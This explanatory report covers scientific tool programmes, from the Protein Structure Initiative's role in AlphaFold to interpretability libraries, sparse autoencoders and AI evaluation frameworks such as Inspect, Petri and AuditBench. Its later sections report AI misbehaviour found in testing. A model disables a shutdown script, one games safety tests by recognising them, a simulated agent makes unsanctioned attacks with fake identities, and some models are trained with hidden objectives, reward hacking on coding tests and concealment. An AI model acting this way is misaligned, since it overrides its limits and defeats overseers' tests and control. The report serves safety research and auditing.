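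AlphaFold learned from protein structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, which describes the archive's European branch, claims that AlphaFold would have been impossible without these structures. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, also say that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to them. Both claims come from people connected with the archive, but *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, written by the developers of that later version, confirms that they trained it on PDB structures.

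How much AlphaFold owes to PSI is a separate question. Standley and colleagues argue that Protein 3000's critics "judged the outcome too hastily", because deep learning needed the PDB to cover a wide range of proteins and structural genomics (the general name for programmes like PSI) explicitly aimed to provide that coverage. Their argument depends on how much of the coverage these programmes provided.

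Structural genomics programmes worldwide had solved just over 14,000 structures by 2021, about 7 per cent of the nearly 200,000 in the archive a year later. PSI's share was between 3 and 5 per cent. But these structures were unusually varied. Khafizov and colleagues found that structural genomics had provided about 10 per cent of new structures over ten years and about half of the new coverage. Its share of new folds, or basic shapes, could be different, because proteins with very different sequences can share a fold. In 2007 the panel thought that researchers might already have found nearly all the folds.

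It is fair to conclude that PSI made AlphaFold's training data more varied, but whether AlphaFold would have been noticeably worse without PSI is unknown. Retraining the system without the structural genomics entries and comparing its predictions could help answer this, but Standley and colleagues do not report such a test. Even this test would not show what would have happened without PSI, because the laboratories that Petsko wanted to fund would also have deposited structures.

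AlphaFold also needed sequence data. To predict a structure, it compares the protein's sequence with many related ones, so it benefits from large sequence collections. The rapid growth in known sequences that made PSI's task look endless in 2007 therefore helped make prediction possible.

PSI also helped modellers measure their progress. For several years its centres supplied most of the test proteins for the CASP modelling contest, partly because they could solve a structure within the contest's four-month schedule. The share of models close enough to the real structure to add useful information rose from 60 per cent in 2002 to 80 per cent in 2006. John Moult, who runs the contest, told Science that PSI's structures had made a very significant contribution, though he did not give PSI all the credit.

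### When to judge a tool programme

A reviewer in 2007 would have found a productive pipeline whose structures few biologists used. By 2021 those structures were part of the training data for AlphaFold, one of the most useful tools in biology. This does not show that the earlier judgement was careless. The panel had doubted that modelling would improve enough within five to ten years to close the gap, and it had not done so by 2017. The panel had also warned that PSI was spending too little on computational methods, and AlphaFold's success suggests that better methods were what was missing.

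PSI's defenders had argued that its structures would take time to prove useful. In March 2008 Ian Wilson, who led one of the large centres, told Science that the benefits would be "very great" in two to three years. In 2010 researchers from his own centre acknowledged in *TOPSAN* that analysing and communicating what the structures revealed about biology "remains a major challenge". People could check Wilson's forecast because it had a date, but they could never disprove a claim that a tool may prove useful one day. PSI is also a flattering example to reason from, because people look back at it knowing about AlphaFold, much as Dyson chose his tools knowing about the revolutions that followed.

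The defence is stronger if its supporters name the use in advance. When the second phase began, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Protein Structure Initiative Advances to Rapid Production Phase* listed predicting the shapes of unknown proteins among the possible uses of PSI's data. AlphaFold was therefore a benefit the planners had hoped for, although it came later than they expected and by a different method. In 2008 David Baker of the University of Washington told *Science* that PSI's structures would also help people design new proteins. One of PSI's centres later helped work out rules for doing this, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for protein design.

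Possible future uses are a better reason to preserve data than to produce more. When NIGMS closed PSI, the structures stayed in the PDB, where AlphaFold's developers could use them. Keeping the archive open was clearly worthwhile, since reproducing its contents would cost an estimated $19 billion. The case for another five years of production, at nearly $60 million a year, was much weaker, because in 2013 nobody knew when a better prediction method would arrive or whether it would need more structures than the archive already held.

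## Shared tools for looking inside AI models

AlphaFold learned from examples to predict protein shapes, so nobody wrote down the rules it follows. The same is true of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it predicts text well. They can look up every weight and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Their open-ended mission is to understand a model well enough to know when to trust it, and they have not agreed on a test for success.

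In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form of this work, researchers try to recover the algorithms a model has learned. *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described the company's research at the time as laying a foundation for this. That research focused on superposition, a model's tendency to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic planned to solve superposition before turning to larger questions, a tools-first approach much like the BRAIN Initiative's.

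Interpretability researchers can record and change every signal in a model, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated microprocessor and still could not explain it. Researchers have therefore built tools for interpreting a model's signals, as well as shared software for recording and changing them.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece as a list of numbers called activations. *Transformer Lens* describes TransformerLens, a free software library that lets a researcher store any of these activations and edit, remove or replace them while the model runs.

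Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can copy the activations at one layer from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Rome", those activations probably carry the information about place that later layers use. The researcher can repeat the swap at other layers to find where this information appears.

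The largest open models need more computing power than most university laboratories have. Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe two tools that address this problem. With NNsight, researchers write an experiment in PyTorch, which many of them already use to build neural networks. They can run it on their own computer or send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University. NDIF keeps large models loaded on shared machines, so many people can experiment on the same copy. The models it offers include Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, according to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*.

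Commercial services such as ChatGPT let users send and receive text, but not observe or alter the computation in between. NDIF's *The Fabric* presents its own service as a way to do both with open models. The NNsight software is free to anyone, while the publicly funded computers are for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator. People who don't write code can run experiments from a web browser.

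NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* claims that users of NDIF and NNsight have published more than 110 papers. This suggests real use, but the count combines papers by people who needed NDIF's computers with papers by people who ran the free software on their own. The abstract *NDIF* also offers the tools to neuroscientists, as a substitute for the detailed whole-brain recordings they still cannot make.

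### How a sparse autoencoder works

Recording activations leaves a researcher with long lists of numbers that mean nothing on their own. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to translate each list into a few recognisable concepts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, set out the version that Google DeepMind uses, which works in four steps:

1. *Score.* The autoencoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and calculates a score for each of M possible concepts, which researchers call latents. M is much larger than n.
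2. *Select.* Each latent has its own threshold. The autoencoder keeps the scores above their thresholds and sets the rest to zero, which gives a list f(x) with few non-zero entries.
3. *Rebuild.* Each latent also has a direction, which is a list of n numbers. The autoencoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its score and adds up the results, along with a constant, to get x̂, an approximation of the original activation.
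4. *Correct.* Training changes the weights and thresholds to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the autoencoder is doing.

In its basic form the loss is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activation. In the second, ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active latents, and λ is the penalty for each one. The autoencoder therefore has to rebuild the activation accurately with few latents.

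In a made-up example, the activation has only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and there are three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). To keep the arithmetic simple, each latent's score is found by multiplying its direction's entries by the matching entries of x and adding the results, without the constants. The scores are then 3.1, 3.9 and 4.98. If every threshold is 4.5, only the third latent is active, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation as 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The squared error is about 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12.

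Lower thresholds on the first two latents and a higher one on the third would let the autoencoder rebuild x exactly, as 3.1 × (1, 0) + 3.9 × (0, 1). But two active latents would add 0.2 to the training loss, so training would favour the single latent, even though it discards a little information. With λ = 0.01, the loss would be about 0.03 for the single latent and 0.02 for the pair, so training would favour the pair. The concepts that an autoencoder finds therefore depend partly on its makers' choice of λ.

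Training does not label the latents, so researchers look at the texts that activate each one most strongly. DeepMind's staff, for example, judged that one latent seemed to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. To label latents in bulk, researchers ask a language model to explain each one and then predict from that explanation how strongly the latent will respond to new texts. This tests the label, but researchers can't check the autoencoder itself against the concepts a language model really uses, because nobody has a list of them.

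### Ready-made autoencoders and circuit maps

A good set of autoencoders is expensive to train, so DeepMind has released two sets for anyone to use. The first, Gemma Scope, came out in 2024 for Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and the second came out in December 2025 for Gemma 3. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), making the second set involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The second set covers every layer of ten models, which come in five sizes, each with a basic and a chat version. The autoencoders have from about 16,000 to a million latents, and the recommended ones typically use 30 to 60 at a time.

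Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people explore the latents without running any code. A visitor can type a sentence and see which latents it activates, along with examples of other texts that activate them.

Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders for studying how one concept leads to another. A transcoder learns to imitate one of the model's processing steps, using a few latents at a time. If a researcher holds fixed the parts of the model that move information between words, the direct effect of one latent on another can be calculated by simple multiplication. Software can then draw an attribution graph, a map of which latents influenced which others as the model produced a particular answer.

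Anthropic developed a version whose latents can affect several later layers at once. In 2025, it released circuit-tracing code that draws these graphs for open models. A researcher can use a graph to form a hypothesis, then suppress one of the latents to see whether the model's answer changes as predicted.

### The test against simple probes

Google DeepMind's team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders before it tested whether they had practical uses. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use them to detect harmful requests, even those that came with a jailbreak (text meant to trick the model into complying).

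The standard tool for this is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. The team compared a probe that used the whole activation with probes that used only one or a few latents. They expected the latent-based probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

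The researchers combined harmful and harmless requests from published collections and added jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They used 4,046 requests for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. Another 3,850 came from different collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the probes had not been trained on.

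They measured each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using one latent could not fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could fit them and handle similar requests, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do best. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

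Another experiment helps explain the result. The team trained ordinary probes on the autoencoders' rebuilt activations instead of the original activations. This made almost no difference on familiar requests, but with the original Gemma Scope autoencoders it lowered performance on unfamiliar ones by about 0.05. The autoencoders had evidently discarded some of the information the probes needed, as the one in the worked example did on a smaller scale.

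The ordinary probe's score was almost perfect, so the test could not have shown sparse autoencoders to be much better than probes. The test also covered only one task. The researchers became less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should have outperformed the probe, since harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts inside the model.

The autoencoders had also helped the ordinary probe. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless requests very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar accidental differences, which would otherwise have misled both kinds of probe.

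### Other comparisons with simple methods

The team changed direction partly because other researchers were getting similar results; one disappointing task would not have been enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods could also find the kind of accidental pattern that the question-mark latent had revealed. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, recalled that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong simple method to compare with.

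Smith and colleagues cited other groups' negative results from using sparse autoencoders to make a model forget dangerous knowledge and to steer it, meaning to change its behaviour by altering its activations. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had found that ordinary probes detected deception better than sparse autoencoders did. In one study of requests related to biological misuse, sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage, though a more flexible kind of probe might have matched them.

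DeepMind's team concluded that the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, and it deprioritized fundamental research on them. It did not call them useless or advise everyone to stop working on them. Part of its reasoning was that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods.

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues raised a more basic criticism in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested autoencoders on artificial data whose correct features they knew in advance, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features. Real models may organise their concepts differently from the artificial data, but the result is a reason not to assume that an autoencoder has found a model's own concepts because its latents look meaningful.

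### The case for keeping them

A linear probe can detect only what a researcher has already thought of and collected examples of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal something nobody was looking for. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still describes sparse autoencoders as a powerful tool for discovery that has shown, for example, that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. Researchers have also used them in auditing contests to uncover a goal that colleagues had trained into a model.

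Google DeepMind said the first Gemma Scope had enabled research including studies of hallucination (when a model makes things up), secrets a model knows, and safer training. The team has an interest in the tool's success, but it named particular uses instead of counting downloads. The evidence would be stronger if each study had also tested whether it could get the same result without the autoencoders.

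The tools have also improved. DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with a newer method that reduces a known fault, in which a specific latent takes over some of the cases that a more general one should cover. The team had lowered the priority of the underlying research before the release. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that this decision still stood, but that the team hoped others would find the tools useful. Releasing them was reasonable because they might help with other people's questions, but it also meant that the team put a great deal of resources into infrastructure based on a method it had doubts about.

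Some companies remain optimistic about interpretability. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that researchers can make advanced AI understandable, and points to the interpretable structure they have already found. Goodfire's business depends on that claim being true. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, offers a more specific defence, citing cases where interpretability helped people build better image and language models. Those cases show that studying a model's internals can be useful, but improving a model doesn't necessarily give people more reason to trust it.

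### Pragmatic interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once hoped to understand models almost completely. Introducing an interview with him, the journalist Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda now thought the most ambitious version of this goal was probably dead. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which his team published in late 2025, explains what they wanted to do instead.

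The team proposed that researchers start from a real safety problem and choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would indicate progress on the problem. Detecting harmful requests was one such task. The team also proposed trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only if those fail.

The team's main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic identified a pattern in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers had learned that they could not rely on a safety test result alone, though they had not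 understood the whole model. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than simple steering.

In another case, DeepMind's team investigated a model's behaviour without needing to look inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems when it learned that it would shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied. Written reasoning can be misleading, as *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) warns, so the team was right to test this explanation by changing the instructions.

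The team's own mistakes also led it to argue for proxy tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful, or whether reducing it made them more useful. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed faster with practical tests. Its focus on reconstruction error resembles the goal displacement that Merton described.

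A proxy task can become a substitute goal too. The team warned that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only models that openly plan to lie, and still miss real deception. It advised researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real problem. This is sensible advice, but it works only if researchers are willing to abandon a task they are doing well on.

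*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that this approach will displace research aimed at understanding models. Research on a model's internals is expensive, and under this approach it must compete with cheaper methods that ignore the internals. By the post's argument, the projects that survive will be those that improve a measured score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

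A commenter on the DeepMind team's post made a related objection, that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The team accepted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to keep doing it. But it thought too many researchers already preferred such work, and suggested that those who did it check after a couple of weeks whether it was leading anywhere.

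### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in late 2025 by a researcher who appears to be on OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that the field should still try to understand models completely. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing one value at a time. Each value gives a small and perhaps misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger quickly shows the programmer which assumptions were wrong.

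The author's second argument is that a method which works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when developers build future models differently. Researchers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. This is a serious problem for the pragmatic approach, because its proxy tasks use current models, and the most dangerous models may not exist yet.

Ambitious researchers can also measure their progress. One test replaces a latent's real activity with the activity its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another disables everything outside a proposed circuit and checks whether the circuit alone produces the behaviour. The author acknowledged that every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Even so, the tests define a result that would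 count as substantial progress, which "understand the brain" never had.

Researchers have made some progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels. The OpenAI author's group has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did so in new models trained to have few connections, which made them easier to understand. The author thought the method could extend to existing models but had not shown this.

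In the comments, a sceptic doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, because AI models contain more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering just one question about a model with certainty, the sceptic argued, would still require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. They saw little reason to call the aim ambitious if it was only to give more reliable answers than other methods do.

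Another commenter replied that if developers use a partial method, such as a detector, to decide how to train a model, they may end up with a model that evades the detector. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead. Like the author, the sceptic still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it might work on very different future models.

Work on both approaches continued in 2026. Later posts that link to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* include a June report on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability, and a January post presenting models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet interpreted. Researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability therefore still have unsolved problems in very small models. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor had more than twice as many transistors as these models have parameters.

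### Keeping the tools working

Interpretability tools can go out of date quickly because AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas a map of the mouse brain will still describe mouse brains in ten years. Autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 do not fit Gemma 3, so DeepMind had to train a new set. Maintaining these tools can therefore mean rebuilding them, as well as correcting errors and paying for storage.

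TransformerLens had a similar problem because, until its third version, the library's developers had to rewrite each new type of model inside their own system before researchers could study it with the library. Rewriting let researchers use the same code on every supported model, but it took a lot of work and could introduce errors. Larson (2026) recalls in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support fell behind the field and requests for particular models piled up. The new version, released in April 2026, keeps each model's original code and adds an adapter that gives researchers the familiar controls. It supports 48 model architectures, up from roughly two dozen families two years earlier.

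Jonah Larson had become the library's primary maintainer only that February, when his predecessor, Bryce Meyer, needed to step back. The two had worked together elsewhere, and Larson had been contributing since the previous autumn, so the handover went smoothly enough for the release to go ahead. This was partly luck, because a library that many researchers use depended on one person knowing a suitable successor. Larson is building an AI tool to write adapters, which could reduce the work, but someone will still have to check that each adapter reproduces the original model's outputs.

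Other parts of the system have their own maintainers. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer directed users of the TransformerLens sparse-autoencoder code to SAELens, a separate library. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* now gives instructions for loading the Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders through SAELens. Anyone who follows them relies on Google for the autoencoders and on another project for the software that loads them, and neither controls the other's plans.

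NDIF has more formal support. The US National Science Foundation had committed $6.19 million to it by August 2025, under an agreement that runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The money covers software and training as well as the computing service. NDIF will need other funding after the agreement ends, because keeping large models running costs money for as long as people use the service.

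NDIF can currently offer only models whose developers have released the weights, so outside researchers cannot use it to examine the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* points out that NNsight lets people experiment on a model without having a copy of its weights. A company could in principle use the same design to give outsiders controlled access to a closed model. It would first have to decide which experiments to allow, since detailed access to a model's internals could help someone copy it or disable its safeguards.

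## Software for testing and auditing AI models

Researchers who cannot see inside closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can still send them text and study the replies. Governments and AI companies learn much of what they know about models' behaviour from such tests, called evaluations. Several organisations have released free software for running them. This software is easier to deliver than an aligned model. An evaluation can show that a model lied in a particular situation, which may help its developers correct the fault, but running more evaluations doesn't by itself make a model safer.

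### A small evaluation in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released its evaluation framework, Inspect, in May 2024. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an evaluation has three components:

- The *dataset* is usually a table of questions, each with a target answer or guidance on marking.
- The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. It may send one prompt, or let the model use software tools over many steps.
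- The *scorer* compares the answer with the target.

The institute's introductory example is based on the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must say where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry", because she moved the sweater herself. If the question were about Noah, who didn't see the move, the answer would be the bucket.

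The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer, and prompts it to criticise and improve that answer. The scorer has a model judge whether the result agrees with the target. Searching for the word "pantry" would take less computation but would also accept the wrong answer "the bucket, not the pantry". Inspect repeats this process for every question, calculates a score and keeps a log that people can read. A researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in the command.

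If the researcher removed the self-criticism step, the score might fall even though the model hadn't changed. A score therefore depends on both the model and the software around it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, saw a small effect of this kind when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect. METR (2026) ran five models on the same tasks in both systems, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. On a newer set of tasks, the two systems gave almost the same results.

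### Organisations that gave up their own software

Apollo Research had spent about a year developing its own evaluation framework and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. After trying the institute's framework, Inspect, for three months, it decided to abandon its own and build all new evaluations on Inspect. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organisation said it expected to lose some control over design, wait longer for new features and possibly spend weeks moving its old tests. It accepted these drawbacks partly because sharing tests with partners who used different software had been "quite painful".

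METR built Vivaria in 2023, completed a similar move in January 2026, and now recommends Inspect for new projects. These two decisions are much better evidence of demand than EBRAINS's count of free accounts, because both organisations gave up tools that already worked.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* adds that other governments use Inspect and that more than 240 people have contributed to its code. It also quotes Apollo as citing features that would have taken months to build, such as secure spaces for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add these features. Apollo was relying on the institute's team to continue the work, which it thought they would do for at least a few years.

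Researchers have also built on Inspect through a companion project, Inspect Evals, which collects ready-to-run tests. It had more than 90 tests in September 2025, according to its page on the funding platform Manifund, and the institute now counts over 200. The page lists METR and the British and American government institutes among its users. Without the collection, they would often have to use unmaintained research code.

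### Using one model to test another

Writers of a fixed set of test questions have to decide in advance what might go wrong. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to explore more widely. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test, such as a model discovering its own mistake while managing a company's accounts. An "auditor" model then plays the user, simulates the results of any software the tested model tries to use, and continues the conversation for many turns. A "judge" model scores the transcript for signs of misaligned behaviour, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first. Anthropic claims that Petri reduces the work of testing an idea to minutes.

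Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the company tried 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models and saw deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. The transcripts show that the models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do. Anthropic released Bloom in December 2025 to measure this. A researcher chooses one behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios and measures how frequent and severe the behaviour is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's scores correlated strongly with the team's own labels and separated ordinary models from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

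The team published results for 16 models on four behaviours, which Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists as delusional sycophancy, instructed sabotage over a long task, self-preservation, and bias in the model's own favour. Bloom generates the test scenarios itself, so a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of them might do so much more or less often with real users, who bring different problems.

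Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but adoption outside the company is more informative. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) mentioned recent work by the UK AI Security Institute, which has since made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Later in 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. A company that tests its competitors with its own tool has an obvious conflict of interest. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, also created Inspect, which means much of the field's testing software now depends on a small group.

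### A finding from before a release

The UK institute's work on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, is the clearest case of Petri producing a finding that bears on alignment. During earlier cybersecurity tests by several organisations, AI agents had attacked real targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same, but testing it on real targets would have been unsafe, so it used Petri to simulate everything outside the model. It also switched off OpenAI's filters for blocking dangerous cyber activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

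In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models and sometimes created fake identities to deceive software developers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra carried out such attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

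The institute could not easily have learned this without a simulator, so the result meets the test for a finding. It also bears on whether a more capable model stays within its instructions, which alignment researchers care about. The rates do not describe what customers would see, since the filters were off. If a developer delayed or retrained a model because of the finding, and the same behaviour then became rarer in a new test, that would be evidence that the finding had advanced the mission.

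### The 2025 auditing game

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a new model cannot tell whether the model is safe or the audit was poor, because nobody knows the model's faults in advance. Researchers can test an audit by planting a fault themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would score highly, including things the graders rewarded by mistake. They also trained it not to reveal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model.

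Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, tried prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders to look at the model's internal concepts. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, much as a member of the public would. The three teams with fuller access found the objective, and the fourth did not.

This is more encouraging for auditors inside an AI company than for those outside. But only one team had restricted access, so its failure could have had other causes, such as its members' skills. The training data also helped considerably, but it would be less useful for finding a fault that nobody had deliberately put there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a different game in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed, and exchanging text was not enough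 there either.

Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because once the players know the answer, organisers need new players or a new model. Results from a single model cannot show which tools work in general.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. The models often disclosed their behaviour when asked, so the team then trained them not to, using either a milder or a more thorough method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of training them in and the two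 ways of preventing disclosure gave 56 models.

The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran 16 investigations of every model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 per set. Results for some of them were:

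| What the agent had besides chat | Investigations that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control over the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
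| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of the three best tools get the model to write outside its usual role as an assistant, where it may reveal what it learned in training. The third keeps the model in that role but forces it to begin its reply with particular words, which can lead to answers it would otherwise avoid. A helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat.

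Tools that read or change a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. With the more thorough training, the agent's success rate was about four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat and in eight with the autoencoders. Two of the helper-based tools each led to 15 successes.

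The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then thoroughly trained not to confess. Nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than chat alone on these models, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a dangerous future model would resemble, so a tool tested only on the easy models could give auditors false confidence.

### Why useful tools did not always help

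While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues ran quick checks on whether a tool's output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on these checks still failed to help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and found three causes.

The agent often did not use the tools it had. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it could use that tool without a helper. Other tools distracted it. When it read Petri's summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions of its own, and many of those were about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

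The remaining cause is that recognising a clue is harder than confirming one, and Kuhn's cathode-ray experimenters had much the same difficulty. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoders gave a good clue by pointing to concepts connected with the input and output of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

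Several of the researchers had helped write Petri, so they had little reason to want it to do poorly. They used its first version with the standard seed instructions, which mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage. Petri's summaries helped the agent find models that agree with users' mistakes, which it did in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 for chat. But they made it worse at finding models that withhold information to protect animals, which it did in 37 investigations instead of 60.

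The study may overstate the tools' usefulness, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, and ten guesses is a generous allowance. It may also understate their usefulness, because Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models and a better investigator might make more of the same tools. All the main results come from one base model. Even so, the gap between 35 and 58 per cent for the same technique is large, and it came from making a tool easier to use. NIH's working group reached a similar conclusion about neuroscience in 2019, when it found that many powerful new methods were too difficult for most laboratories.

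### How quickly a test wears out

Tests for AI models, like interpretability tools but unlike a brain atlas, can become useless when the models change, even if the tests contain no mistakes. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every puzzle, while the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on a like-for-like basis.

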